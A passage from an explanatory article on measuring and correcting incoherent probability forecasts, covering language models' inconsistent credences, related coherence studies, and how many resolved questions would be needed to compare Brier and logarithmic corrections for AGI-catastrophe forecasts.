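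The next-word method consistently gave too little probability to the claim that a label didn't apply, and in 196 of the 480 pairs Qwen rejected both a claim and its negation. The equally weighted Brier correction would raise both credences by the same amount, even though the bias is mainly in one of them. An analyst who knew this could give the other credence more weight. The weights would have to be specific to the model and method, because Qwen's written probabilities tended to add up to more than 1.

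In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) measured distance to the nearest coherent system directly. They used the internal activity of 12 models to estimate the models' beliefs about single statements and conditional ones of the form "Given x, P". The root-mean-square change needed for coherence had a median between 0.015 and 0.062, depending on the subject. Their coherent set differs from the one used for D and T because they allow a statement to be true, false or neither. They use the distance to check that their estimates roughly fit together, not to produce better answers.

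The work closest to a test of correction is by Daniel Paleka and colleagues, who published a set of consistency checks for language model forecasters in 2025. According to Andrews and Sarkar, Paleka's group showed that incoherent forecasts can be improved on average across events, whatever the outcome. Like the dominance theorem, this result guarantees an improvement but doesn't show how large it is on real questions. Feng adds that models that did better on the checks also tended to get better Brier scores later, which is again a correlation across models.

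### Testing corrections for AI catastrophe

D and T won't resolve until 2040 unless AGI causes a catastrophe sooner. Until forecasts like these resolve, researchers can measure their incoherence but not their accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B was three to four times as incoherent about stock returns two, five and ten years ahead as it was about the next day's.

Even the outcome would be very weak evidence about whether 1/7 or 0.15 was the better correction. Under both the Brier and logarithmic scores, 1/7 gets the lower penalty if AGI doesn't arrive, because it is the lower number, and 0.15 gets the lower penalty if AGI arrives, with or without a catastrophe. Since 0.15 is only 1.05 times 1/7, seeing a catastrophe would favour 0.15 only slightly.

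A fair test needs many linked questions that have resolved. Suppose the two corrections are 1/7 and 0.15 on each of a set of independent questions, and 15% of the events happen. It would take about 15,000 questions for the likelihood ratio to typically reach 20 to 1 in favour of 0.15. No one is likely to collect that many, and such a small difference wouldn't justify the effort.

Larger clashes are much easier to test. For stated credences of 0.10 and 0.001, the Brier correction is about 0.05 and the logarithmic correction is about 0.01. If one of those is the true frequency, roughly 75 to 120 independent questions would be enough to reach the same odds. Forecasting platforms could look for such pairs among short-term questions about AI, such as whether a model will reach a given benchmark score by June and whether it will by December.

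The questions would have to include enough events that happen, because if almost all of them were about disasters that never occurred, whichever correction gave lower probabilities would look better. Applying the result to D and T would also require assuming that people's errors about AGI and catastrophe resemble their errors about benchmark scores, which nobody can check until some of the larger questions resolve.
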